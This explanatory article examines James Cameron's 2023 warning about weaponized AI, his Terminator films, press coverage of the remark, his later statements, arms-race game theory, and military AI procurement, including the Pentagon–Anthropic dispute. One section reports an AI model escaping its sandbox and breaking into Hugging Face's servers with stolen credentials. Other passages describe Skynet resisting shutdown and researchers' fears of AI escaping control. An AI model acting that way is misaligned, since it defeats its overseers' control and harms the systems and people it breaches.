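# James Cameron's 2023 warning that weaponized AI is the biggest danger

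## What Cameron said in 2023 and what The Terminator shows

James Cameron, the Canadian director of *Titanic* and *Avatar*, also directed and co-wrote *The Terminator* (1984), in which a robot assassin arrives from a future where a military computer has started a nuclear war and is hunting down the survivors. In July 2023 a television journalist asked him whether AI might really cause human extinction, and Cameron called the weaponization of AI "the biggest danger." Weaponization here means building AI into weapons, or into the systems that choose targets and direct forces. Cameron predicted an arms race like the nuclear one, and described fighting so fast that people could not stop it.

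### The interview in Ottawa

Cameron had come to Ottawa to open an exhibition at the Royal Canadian Geographical Society's headquarters. The exhibition covered his deep-sea dives and included the *Deepsea Challenger*, the submersible he piloted to the deepest part of the ocean in 2012. CTV News' write-up of the interview, *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*, gives the day only as "Tuesday." Nerdbot (2023), an entertainment site, quoted the interview on Thursday, July 20, so the Tuesday was July 18.

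AI was in the news for two reasons. Seven weeks earlier, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures had signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Hollywood, about 160,000 actors and other media professionals had just joined more than 11,000 screenwriters on strike, and both unions wanted protection against studios using AI to replace their members.

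Vassy Kapelos, the broadcaster's chief political correspondent, spent most of the interview on the ocean and raised AI just before the end. Mediaite's *James Cameron Believes AI Can Spark a ‘Nuclear Arms Race’* quotes her question in full. Kapelos said that *The Terminator* had once seemed a fantasy but that most of the "so-called godfathers of AI" now saw a risk of human extinction, and she asked whether Cameron shared their concern. He replied that he "absolutely" did and added, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." TheWrap's *James Cameron Predicts ‘The Equivalent of a Nuclear Arms Race’* describes him as half joking.

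Cameron then said that the motives of those who fund AI shape what it learns. Companies that build it to dominate a market teach it "greed," and those who build it for defense teach it "paranoia." He didn't explain how a machine would pick up its owner's motives, and the point works better as a remark about the owners. He went on to discuss weaponization and what he called the equivalent of a nuclear arms race. He gave the familiar reason that if our side holds back, "the other guys are for sure going to build it," and so the contest escalates. An AI arms race here means rival states building military AI faster because each expects the other to do so.

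Cameron's last step was combat. He asked his listeners to imagine a battle with "the whole thing just being fought by the computers," too fast for people to intercede and with no ability to de-escalate, meaning to take steps with an opponent to reduce the level of violence. CTV News and Mediaite end their accounts there, but TheWrap prints the rest of his answer, which is the best part of the argument. Cameron said that such fighting might escalate to nuclear war, and then "de-escalation is the name of the game." De-escalation needs a pause, and the "AIs will not" take one. This explains why speed would be so bad, which is otherwise unclear because a fast war might also be a short one. The worry is that the machines would leave people no time to reconsider.

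Specialists call a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. They say there is a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. Cameron used neither term. The scene goes well beyond a single autonomous weapon, because computers run the entire battle and anyone who had to approve each move would be too slow. Weaponized AI also includes much milder cases, such as a program that only suggests targets to an officer, who then decides.

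The two main texts of the interview differ in small ways that don't change the warning. In Mediaite's transcript, Cameron's reply to the extinction question begins with "No," which the rest of the sentence contradicts. CTV News leaves out the "No" but includes his words about the race escalating, which are missing from the transcript.

In his warning, Cameron gave no date or probability. He named no other danger from AI for comparison, and he did not say whether he was ranking the dangers of AI or dangers in general. The question had been about extinction, so he may have meant that weaponization was the most likely cause of it. He may equally have meant that weaponization was the worst of AI's harms, whether or not it led to extinction.

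### What else he was saying at the time

Cameron had raised the idea before that summer. On the podcast *SmartLess* in December 2022, he said that AI could be great but "could literally be the end of the world." SlashFilm's *Director James Cameron Believes The Events In The Terminator Could Happen* quotes his remarks at length. He complained that AI scientists laughed when he raised a hand at their seminars and called him the "Skynet Guy," after the computer in his films. He replied to them that "no technology has ever not been weaponized." Taken literally, that is hard to defend unless any use by an army counts as weaponization, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a technology as useful as AI will not be the exception.

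He also asked whether people wanted to fight "something smarter than us that isn't us." That is a different fear, closer to what researchers call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. He mused that an AI might already have taken over the world and be running the media, which would explain "how absurd everything is right now." It is hard to know how seriously to take this.

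In May 2023, Cameron spoke at the Dell Technologies World conference. JoBlo's *James Cameron revealed that he has started writing a new Terminator movie* (2023) quotes a tweet by Roderick Mercado, a marketer at Dell, who wrote that Cameron had begun a new *Terminator* script three months earlier but wanted to see how AI "shakes out" before continuing. ScreenWeek's *James Cameron sta scrivendo un nuovo Terminator* (2023) reproduces a similar tweet from a fan account. The two tweets are weak evidence for Cameron's exact words, though the sentiment fits his other statements at the time.

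Later on the day of the interview, at the exhibition opening, Cameron compared the human brain favorably with AI in a conversation with Joe MacInnis, the physician and diver who had advised him on the 2012 descent. CTV News' *James Cameron on deep sea exploration, artificial intelligence* reports that he told "anybody that's worried about AI being better than us" that a chatbot needs an acre of processors drawing 10 to 20 megawatts to sound "kind of human," while people manage it with "three pounds of meat." Despite their different tone, these remarks are compatible with his warning that morning, because a machine can be a poor substitute for a person in most respects and still react faster in a fight. Answering a question about ocean conservation, he also spoke of "certain existential risks as a species right now" and called for more research on carbon dioxide and ocean acidification. This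 is another reason not to read "the biggest danger" as a ranking of everything that threatens humanity.

He was just as unimpressed by AI as a writer. When Kapelos asked whether he would make a film from an AI's script, he answered that a "disembodied mind" regurgitating what embodied minds had said about love, fear and mortality would produce "word salad" and never move an audience. GamesRadar's *James Cameron has the final word on AI* quotes him adding, "You have to be human to write that." He said he would not be interested in such a script, and Mediaite's quotation continues "unless they were really good," a qualification missing from the broadcaster's text. He suggested waiting 20 years and said that if an AI wins the Oscar for best screenplay, "we've got to take them seriously."

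No AI can pass under the current rules, because the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) requires a screenplay to be human-authored. A year earlier, the academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* said that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and left voters to weigh how far a human was at the heart of the work. As Binns and Thomas (2026) point out in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, the academy still has not banned AI from filmmaking, so a writer who used it along the way might still win. Unless the academy changes its rules again before 2043, the lack of an AI winner will not be evidence of how well machines write.

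### "I warned you guys in 1984"

In the 1984 film, viewers learn about Skynet mostly from Kyle Reese, a soldier who has come back from 2029 to protect a waitress named Sarah Connor. A company called Cyberdyne Systems built Skynet for the American commands in charge of nuclear forces and air defense. Reese describes new, powerful "defense network computers" that were "trusted to run it all." The system "got smart," saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond." After the nuclear war that followed, machines herded the survivors into extermination camps. Sarah's future son John led a resistance that was about to win when Skynet sent a Terminator back to kill Sarah before he was born. Reese explains this in a few lines of dialogue while he and Sarah hide in a parking garage, and the rest of the film is a chase.

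Much of what people now remember about Skynet comes from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), in which a reprogrammed Terminator recounts its history. Cyberdyne's computers fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes the Terminator's line, "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." The system learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterstrike will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

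The 1984 film already has a computer that controls nuclear weapons and decides faster than any human could. The 1991 sequel added the deliberate removal of people from the decision and the failed attempt to shut the computer down. Neither film has the arms race Cameron described in his 2023 answer. The Cold War is in the background of the first, but no rival power is rushing to build its own Skynet.

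Cameron's prose outline for the film, *Terminator* (1982), gives the claim some support. It describes an artificial intelligence "created to control the bombers and launch the missiles," which one day decides to get rid of "the folly that was Man." Sarah finds the manufacturer's address in Silicon Valley and resolves to wreck the plant. By sending its assassin, Cameron writes, the computer "has sent them a warning, inadvertently," that might still prevent the holocaust. So Cameron had thought about a disaster that people could prevent if they heeded the signs. But the warning is for Sarah, within the plot, and her plan is missing from the 1984 film. It returned seven years later in the sequel, as the raid on Cyberdyne.

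Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr, writing for the Associated Press, doubt that Cameron meant *The Terminator* as a warning. They contrast him with Kathryn Bigelow, whose *A House of Dynamite* (2025) was an open attempt to alarm people about nuclear weapons, and they recall the story that *The Terminator* began with a fever dream. Cameron was ill in Rome in 1982 when he dreamed of a metal torso holding kitchen knives and dragging itself out of an explosion, and he set out to write a low-budget slasher film like *Halloween* based on it. The dream is weak evidence of the film's purpose because it contained a robot but no defense computer. Cameron invented the computer later, and he might have had a serious point in mind when he did.

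In 2017 the *Hollywood Reporter* asked Cameron whether his opinion of AI had changed since he first thought of the story for *The Terminator*. Skydance's *James Cameron Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reproduces his answer: "At the time, I was just trying to get a plot mechanism." He had wanted an enemy from the future so that he could shoot in the streets of Los Angeles. When he gave the interview, he was promoting a new *Terminator* film as relevant to modern fears of AI, so he had reason to claim foresight, but he did not. He did say that his first two *Terminator* films dealt with "angst" about apocalyptic threats, including nuclear weapons, but in "a fantasy context."

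Critics have read the film both ways. Smithsonian magazine's *James Cameron on the Future of Cinema* counts it among his "morality tales about technology's risks," and Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) links it to unchecked technological advance under President Reagan. A BBC article, reposted as Adom Online's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, describes it as anti-war and largely anti-machine but with "very little to say about AI itself." The BBC's reading seems the most accurate. A viewer in 1984 could have come away fearing nuclear war and computers in charge of it, but Cameron was not trying to predict the future.

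If Cameron warned anyone, he did so in 2017. In an interview that year, reproduced by Skydance, he said that business would teach a machine greed and that defense would teach it "to kill." By 2023 he had softened "to kill" to "paranoia." He was also already describing the AI race in 2017. Vladimir Putin had recently said that the nation that perfected AI would dominate the world, and Cameron argued that this gave everybody a justification to weaponize it. He was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, which he said some leading scientists expected in 10 to 30 years.

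### How far he agreed with the researchers

Kapelos had asked whether Cameron shared the fears of the "godfathers," and Cameron said he did, but he shared only about half of them. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio worried about people misusing AI, including in weapons, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organization behind the Statement on AI Risk, listed weaponization among the urgent risks. Hinton and Bengio also feared that an AI more capable than its makers could pursue goals they never intended, resist correction, and escape human control altogether. That fear is much closer to Skynet than anything in Cameron's reply. In the battle he described, states build the machines on purpose, the machines do what they were built to do, and people lose control because they are too slow. This could happen even if the AI were no smarter than a person and had no goals of its own.

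That makes his warning narrower than the researchers' and easier to check, because checking it doesn't require settling whether a machine could turn on its makers. Two of his claims in the interview can be tested, that an AI arms race will come and that fighting will become too fast for humans to control. Cameron was surer of the first. He said "we will get into" a race, but described the computers' war as something "you could imagine." The second claim requires more than fast weapons, since missiles already leave no time to negotiate. Commanders would also have to lose the chance to stop the fighting once it had begun.

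## How the press reported the warning and what Cameron has said since

Most headlines featured Cameron's joke about his 1984 warning rather than his serious remarks about an arms race and a battle that nobody can stop. CTV News itself began its headline with "I warned you guys in 1984." Of twelve outlets that covered the interview that summer, eleven mentioned the old warning in their headlines, two mentioned an arms race, and one mentioned weaponization.

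### The joke in the headlines

GameSpot's *James Cameron On Rise Of AI* and JoBlo's *James Cameron on AI* both ended their headlines with the 1984 line, and JoBlo opened its article with the last human alive saying, "We should have listened to him." Al-Sibai, in *James Cameron Says He Tried to Warn Us About AI*, took the remark as an "I told you so." By contrast, My Modern Met made clear in *'Terminator' Director James Cameron Playfully Reminds Us That He Warned Us* that he was being playful.

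Fox News' *James Cameron says AI 'weaponization' is 'biggest danger'* put the joke at the end of its headline, while TheWrap's headline omitted it and led with the arms race. TheWrap also reported that Cameron agreed with AI experts that weaponization was the biggest threat to humanity, but that ranking was his own. The experts he had endorsed were worried about extinction, however it came about.

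Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, so some outlets made the interview a story about film jobs. The Daily Wire's *'I Warned You Guys In 1984!'* said that Cameron "unleashes on the rise of AI in film," but in the article itself he doubted that AI threatened writers much and worried about weapons instead. GamesRadar began with screenplays and covered his wider fears later. PC Gamer was fairer, with a headline saying that AI wasn't going to take over Hollywood but might wipe out humanity.

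The Daily Wire also moved Cameron's joke about an old film. He had made it at the start, in reply to the question about extinction, but the Daily Wire printed it right after his sentence about computers fighting too fast for people. Both were inside the same quotation marks, so the joke reads like the conclusion of his argument about war.

Most of these articles quoted the arms-race sentence but did not investigate it. Al-Sibai and The Daily Wire both quoted it in full, but neither named a country that was building such weapons or asked a specialist whether Cameron was right.

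The Mary Sue's *James Cameron Is Taking Credit for Warning Everyone About AI Because 'Terminator'* disputed Cameron's claim to credit. Its writer, Kate Hudson, teased him for his "healthy ego" and pointed out that murderous machines were an old theme, citing *Westworld* (1973) and *Blade Runner* (1982). Better examples would have been *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which the United States hands its nuclear missiles to a computer, and *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Both came out before *The Terminator* (1984). Hudson still accepted the warning, writing that Cameron was "not wrong about anything."

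### An old quotation in new articles

The 1984 line was often repeated without its date. In *James Cameron's AI Warning*, Riham (2025) wrote in September that Cameron had "just dropped a chilling truth" and quoted the two-year-old CTV interview as if it were recent. 911 Hot FM, an Australian radio station, ran his sentence about computers fighting without a date, next to a dated quotation from 2025. Fortress of Solitude, a South African entertainment site, wrote in 2025 that he had spoken to CTV "last year", a phrase it had used correctly in 2024 and may have copied.

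BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* was more careful and gave the date in the text, but anyone who saw only the headline would have expected a new prediction. Cameron is partly to blame, because he kept using the line himself. Some of what he said after 2023 was new, but the repeated quotation tended to obscure it.

### The seat at Stability AI

On September 24, 2024, Cameron joined the board of Stability AI, a company best known for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. In the announcement (Stability AI, 2024), he recalled working at the forefront of computer-generated imagery three decades earlier and called combining it with generative AI "the next wave." His reasons were all about filmmaking, and the announcement contained nothing about weapons.

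Cameron gave a fuller account in April 2025 on *Boz to the Future*, a podcast hosted by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Meta's *Boz to the Future Episode 23* mentions that Cameron's company Lightstorm Vision had recently signed a partnership with Bosworth's division to make 3D entertainment for its headsets. Cameron said that in the past he would have founded a company to work out what the technology could do. He had joined Stability AI instead, he said, to learn what developers were aiming for and to fit their models into the work of visual effects artists. Popverse's *Avatar creator James Cameron is cautiously pro-generative AI* quotes him as saying that his goal was "not necessarily" to make a pile of money.

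Cameron said studios had to halve the cost of effects to keep making films like *Dune*. He wanted artists to finish each shot twice as fast and move on to the next thing, rather than have half of them laid off. But a film that needs half the labor employs half as many people, or the same people for half as long. Everyone keeps a full workload only if studios order about twice as much effects work, and Cameron offered no evidence that they would.

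On the same podcast, Cameron said that the law should judge an AI system by what it produces rather than the material it learned from. He compared the system to a screenwriter, who may watch anything but may not copy *Star Wars*, according to TheWrap's *James Cameron Reveals What Makes Him Hopeful Yet 'Queasy' About AI*. Cameron had an interest in this view because he was a board member of Stability AI, which Getty Images was then suing over its training data.

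### AGI from a company

A month after joining the board, Cameron warned about an arms race in a video message to a summit on AI and robotics in Washington. The host was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organization that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to help the United States compete in AI and other technologies. Wolters (2024), in *James Cameron*, gives the date as October 23 and describes the summit's purpose as charting "a national strategy for leadership in AI-enabled robotics."

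Blaze Media's *'The Terminator' creator warns* quotes much of the message. Cameron expected AGI to come from a technology company's research rather than a government program. He called this "a scarier scenario" than the one in *The Terminator*, if only because it was really happening. People would share the world with "a superintelligent entity that follows the goals of a corporation," which they had never voted for and which would have access to their messages, beliefs and whereabouts. Companies already watch their users closely to sell to them, and he thought this could quickly turn into "digital totalitarianism."

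Predicting that a company would develop artificial general intelligence first was fairly safe in 2024, when companies already built all the leading models. The prediction is also partly consistent with The Terminator, in which a company, Cyberdyne, built the AI. In the film, the danger began when the government put that AI in charge of the missiles, whereas in Cameron's 2024 message the company is dangerous while it still owns the AI.

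Donald Kendal wrote in Blaze Media that Cameron's warning was "not about rogue AI launching missiles," but this misses half of the warning. In June 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) posted a clip of Cameron's remarks. According to its caption, he thought that once AGI exists, it would take about ten minutes for someone to attach it to a weapon system after an adversary had done so first. The ten minutes is the caption writer's paraphrase and presumably a figure of speech. The reasoning is the same as in his 2023 remark about "the other guys." The two halves of his message form one story, in which a company makes the AGI and rival states then arm it.

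Cameron also said developers should build goals and limits that serve humanity into AI, perhaps starting from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But he asked whose morality they would use: "Christian, Islamic, Buddhist, Democrat, Republican?" He didn't mention that Asimov's first law forbids robots to hurt people, which would rule out most of the weapons he was worried about.

### Nuclear weapons and superintelligence

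In August 2025, Cameron talked to *Rolling Stone* about Charles Pellegrino's book *Ghosts of Hiroshima*, which he planned to adapt into a film. *James Cameron warns of 'Terminator-style apocalypse' as AI and weapons systems converge* (Bucksbaum, 2025), in *Entertainment Weekly*, quotes the interview at length. Cameron saw a danger in combining AI with weapons "even up to the level of nuclear weapon systems," including those used for a counterstrike. He said the time to decide was so short that "it would take a superintelligence to be able to process it."

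Cameron hoped that "maybe we'll be smart and keep a human in the loop," but added that people are fallible and that their mistakes had already brought the world close to nuclear war. This is a harder problem than the one he described in 2023, because the person in the loop might make the mistake. He left it unresolved, ending with "So I don't know." The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause 'Terminator-Style' Nuclear Apocalypse* and The A.V. Club both kept those words. Bucksbaum's article and GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* cut them, which made him sound surer than he was.

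Cameron then named three existential threats that were peaking at the same time: damage to the climate and the natural world, nuclear weapons, and superintelligence. He had not listed superintelligence as a separate danger in the CTV interview. Yet he immediately wondered whether it might be "the answer," though he insisted he was not predicting this. He didn't explain how it would help. Presumably he meant that a mind quick enough to follow a nuclear crisis might also be wise enough to end one, although speed doesn't guarantee wisdom.

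In the same passage, Cameron played down his foresight but still treated AI as a danger. He said people "make a little too much" of his having predicted that AI would be "a bad thing," which can be read as a retraction, but he immediately added that "we exist in that world right now." He then asked whether a superintelligence would help people or end up in charge of missile defense because it reacts faster than they can, and answered, "who knows?" He also recalled that people in the 1930s had welcomed nuclear energy as a way to feed the world, and said its first real use was "the incineration of two cities."

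By October he sounded less hesitant. He told the Australian program *7.30* that it used to be science fiction for countries to get into an arms race and connect AI to their weapons and their "nuclear command and control." "It's not science fiction anymore," he said. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack and order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Ferguson and Freri, in *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*, do not report which country or system he had in mind. He combined three separate claims, about an arms race, AI in conventional weapons and AI in nuclear command, in a sentence or two.

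Cameron complained that society was doing too little to "put the brakes on" superintelligence, and that "a bunch of rich people trying to get richer" were racing to build it first. He was also struggling with his next *Terminator* script, because AI was developing so fast that he couldn't think of a story "that won't be obsolete in a year."

Around the end of 2025, Cameron was a guest on the podcast of Michael Biehn, who played Kyle Reese in *The Terminator*. Fox News reports that Cameron discussed alignment, the effort to make AI pursue human good, and said the "fundamental problem" was that people can't agree on what is best for human beings. He had asked in 2024 whose morality to use, and on the podcast he turned that question into a general objection.

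The objection is sound for many questions. People disagree about religion, liberty and how to share wealth, and an AI that settled these questions for everyone would impose some people's answers on the rest. The objection is much weaker for an AI like Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity. Every moral tradition on Cameron's list condemns that, so moral disagreement would not explain the attempt. The AI's makers would have failed to give it a rule that nearly everyone accepts. Getting a machine to follow such a rule reliably is a separate, technical problem, and Cameron said little about it.

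### Did he change his mind?

Two days after the Stability AI announcement, Pernalete (2024), in *How James Cameron Went From Warning Us About AI to Joining Skynet*, accused him of joining an arms race that would end in a superintelligence like the one in his films. Fox News published *'Terminator' director James Cameron flip-flops on AI* the following spring. In June 2026, Roberts (2026) wrote in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* that Cameron himself should pay attention to *Terminator 2*.

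Part of the flip-flop came from Fox News' own retelling. In 2023 it correctly reported that he feared weaponization. By April 2025 it was reporting that Cameron had "denounced the use of AI," and in January 2026 it wrote that he had denounced the use of AI "in films," citing his sentence about weaponization as evidence. He hadn't said that. His complaint about film in 2023 was that an AI couldn't write a moving script, and his view has hardly changed since. He told *Rolling Stone* that he "utterly" rejected the idea of AI replacing actors and filmmakers, and CBS (2025) reported that he found an AI-made character and performance without an actor "horrifying." He also announced that *Avatar: Fire and Ash* would open with a statement that nobody had used generative AI to make it.

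On Matthew Belloni's podcast *The Town*, Cameron defended himself by saying that critics lump together "two massively different flavors of AI": the generative tools used in film and artificial superintelligence, which without guardrails "will be Skynet." He wanted Hollywood to police its own use of the tools, with help from the directors' and actors' guilds, because government regulation was "a blunt instrument." Den of Geek also confused the two in its headline about Cameron, which included the words "Only Self-Policing Will Prevent AI From Becoming Skynet." Cameron had recommended self-policing for film studios. It would be an odd remedy for the rich people he accused of racing each other to superintelligence, and he has never said who should restrain them.

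The distinction answers most of the charge, because a person can want a program that fills in the background of a shot and still dread an AI that chooses targets. When Stability AI (2026) announced new funding in August, incoming board member Thomas Laffont said that the company was building creative tools while others built "generalized AI." Laffont was describing his own company, but his description fits its products.

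In 2022 Cameron had said that "no technology has ever not been weaponized." Image generators are an obvious example, since a government can use them to fake evidence of an atrocity or a surrender. By his own rule he should have expected that, yet he has spoken of Stability AI, which makes image generators, only as a help to artists. The funding announcement also named him and Schmidt as investors, so his opinions about copyright now deserve more suspicion than his opinions about weapons.

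Cameron's argument about the arms race has barely changed since 2017. The biggest change is in where he thinks the danger starts. In 2023 he already said companies were teaching AI "greed," but the catastrophe he described was a war between states. Since October 2024 he has also feared what companies might build and own, with or without a war. His remarks about nuclear command show that he still worries about governments. He also now talks regularly about a mind superior to ours, which brings him closer to Hinton and Bengio than he was in 2023.

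### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, an advanced OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. The model reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called the incident the first of its kind. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, called it "the first true AI safety incident." July 22 became known as "Skynet Day."

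A Detroit television station published the Associated Press's account as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026). *Fortune* ran the same story under a headline that began "James Cameron tried to warn us," although Kellman and Bahr doubt in the text that he did. They also returned to the CTV interview, quoting Cameron on weaponization as "the biggest danger" and then "You have no ability to de-escalate," but omitting his words in between about computers fighting in a combat theater. They quoted him saying in a 2024 video that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing," but included no comment from him on the break-in.

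With the missing words restored, the quotation hardly fits the event. Nobody had built the model into a weapon or sent it against Hugging Face, and there was no enemy to de-escalate with. The machines in Cameron's battle work as their owners intend, but this model did something its makers had tried to prevent, which is the loss of control that Hinton and Bengio feared. If any of Cameron's warnings applies, it is his later one about what might come out of a company's laboratory.

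A model's ability to break into a company's servers becomes a weapon when somebody decides to use it as one, and nobody had done so at Hugging Face. An army would want that ability, though, and an armed system that ignored its limits in the same way would be worse than anything Cameron described to CTV. The software that helps the Israeli military pick its targets, which Kellman and Bahr mention in the same article, fits Cameron's quotation much better.

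## Are states in an AI arms race?

Cameron's case for an arms race rests on one sentence: "if we don't build it, the other guys are for sure going to build ..." Spelled out, the argument is that a government can't see what its rival is developing or how the rival means to use it. Being caught without a weapon seems worse than building one unnecessarily, so the government builds one as a precaution. The rival sees this but not the motive, so it builds one too. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry and speeds up.

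Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and their response can leave everyone worse off. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed this to the lack of any authority above states that could make and enforce laws. It can happen even when every state is content with the world as it is. Other arms buildups are a response to a known threat. Ukraine has become one of the most inventive users of military AI while defending itself against Russia's invasion.

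### When restraint can last

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build a weapon, and each scores the possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table shows one state's scores in two versions of this choice. The other state's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| This state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 3 | 4 |
| Builds | Refrains | 4 | 3 |
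| Builds | Builds | 2 | 2 |
| Refrains | Builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state always does better by building AI weapons. If its rival refrains, it gets 4 points for building and 3 for refraining. If its rival builds, it gets 2 for building and 1 for refraining. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by building.

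The stag hunt swaps the top two scores. Its name comes from a story of Rousseau's, retold by Jervis, about hunters who eat well if they trap a stag together but can each be tempted away by smaller game. A state that builds alone now does worse than it would if both refrained, perhaps because the weapon endangers its owner. Each state therefore does best by matching what its rival does. If the rival refrains with probability *p*, refraining scores 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and building scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so refraining is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections, or anything else that makes each side more confident that the other will refrain, can keep both from building.

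Cameron's "for sure" sets *p* at zero. At zero, a state should build in either game, so his claim doesn't help identify which game states are playing. In a stag hunt, the belief can also be self-fulfilling, because two governments that are each sure the other will build will both build.

Inspections can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, where they limit the gain from cheating. A cheat who is caught early gets the payoff of 4 only briefly before the rival starts building and both drop to 2. The nuclear treaties of the 1970s worked roughly like this, because satellites could count missile silos and submarines.

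Inspectors have nothing similar to count in software. A setting may determine whether a drone waits for a person's permission to fire, and the drone looks the same from outside either way. An update takes minutes, so an inspector who sees the version that waits can't know which version will fly in a war. Reading the code closely would also show the inspector how to defeat the weapon, so no army would want to allow it. Even with full access, an inspector might not be able to tell how a large AI model would behave. At a court hearing in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon had been using that model, and a rival's would be harder to judge.

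Most military AI fits the prisoner's dilemma. An army gains from software that plans supply routes or sorts intelligence whatever its rival does, and would probably want it even without a rival. Weapons that choose human targets on their own are closer to a stag hunt, since an unreliable one threatens the side that owns it. But without a way to check on each other, states are likely to treat these weapons as a prisoner's dilemma too. Jervis thought the security dilemma eased when a state could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes that hard, because software that spots an incoming drone is not very different from software that guides one.

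### What governments have bought since 2023

Cameron's prediction depends on states building military AI faster in response to each other. The competition had begun well before he spoke. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Six weeks after the interview, on August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within two years. She said the program was meant to counter China's advantage in numbers, which makes it a clear case of a state arming in response to a rival. The program had delivered hundreds by the deadline, according to press accounts.

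The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. For 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which got their own section of the budget for the first time, and for 2027 it asked for about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. These categories differ, and a remotely piloted drone may not contain any AI. Some of the thirtyfold rise therefore comes from the change in categories, but probably not all of it.

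China publishes only a total for its official defense budget, which doesn't show how much goes to AI. That total grew by a steady 7.2 percent a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Chinese military doctrine calls for "intelligentized" warfare, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 the army displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. American planners have to guess at the rest, which fits the first step of the security dilemma.

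Technology companies moved toward the military over the same period. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, to improve defenses against drones, and warned that the United States could lose its technological edge to China. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. NATO bought a version of Maven from the software company Palantir in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, and called this one of the fastest purchases in its history.

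The American side fits Cameron's account well, including the reasons officials and companies gave. The last step in his account, in which each side speeds up because the other does, is harder to establish. China's published figures can't show whether its military AI programs grew in response to American ones.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

One of those four companies, Anthropic, then tried to set limits. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. At a meeting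 on February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, but wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." He offered to help make them more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted. The statement opens with the need to "defeat our autocratic adversaries," so even the company that refused shared Cameron's premise about rivals. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If both sides meant what they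 said, their dispute was more about who would make later decisions on these weapons than about what to build in 2026.

On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth penalized Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, ordering every federal agency to stop using its products, and barring defense contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei had already pointed out that the government was threatening both to label Claude a security risk and to use emergency powers to compel its supply, which would treat it as essential. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which it said respected similar principles.

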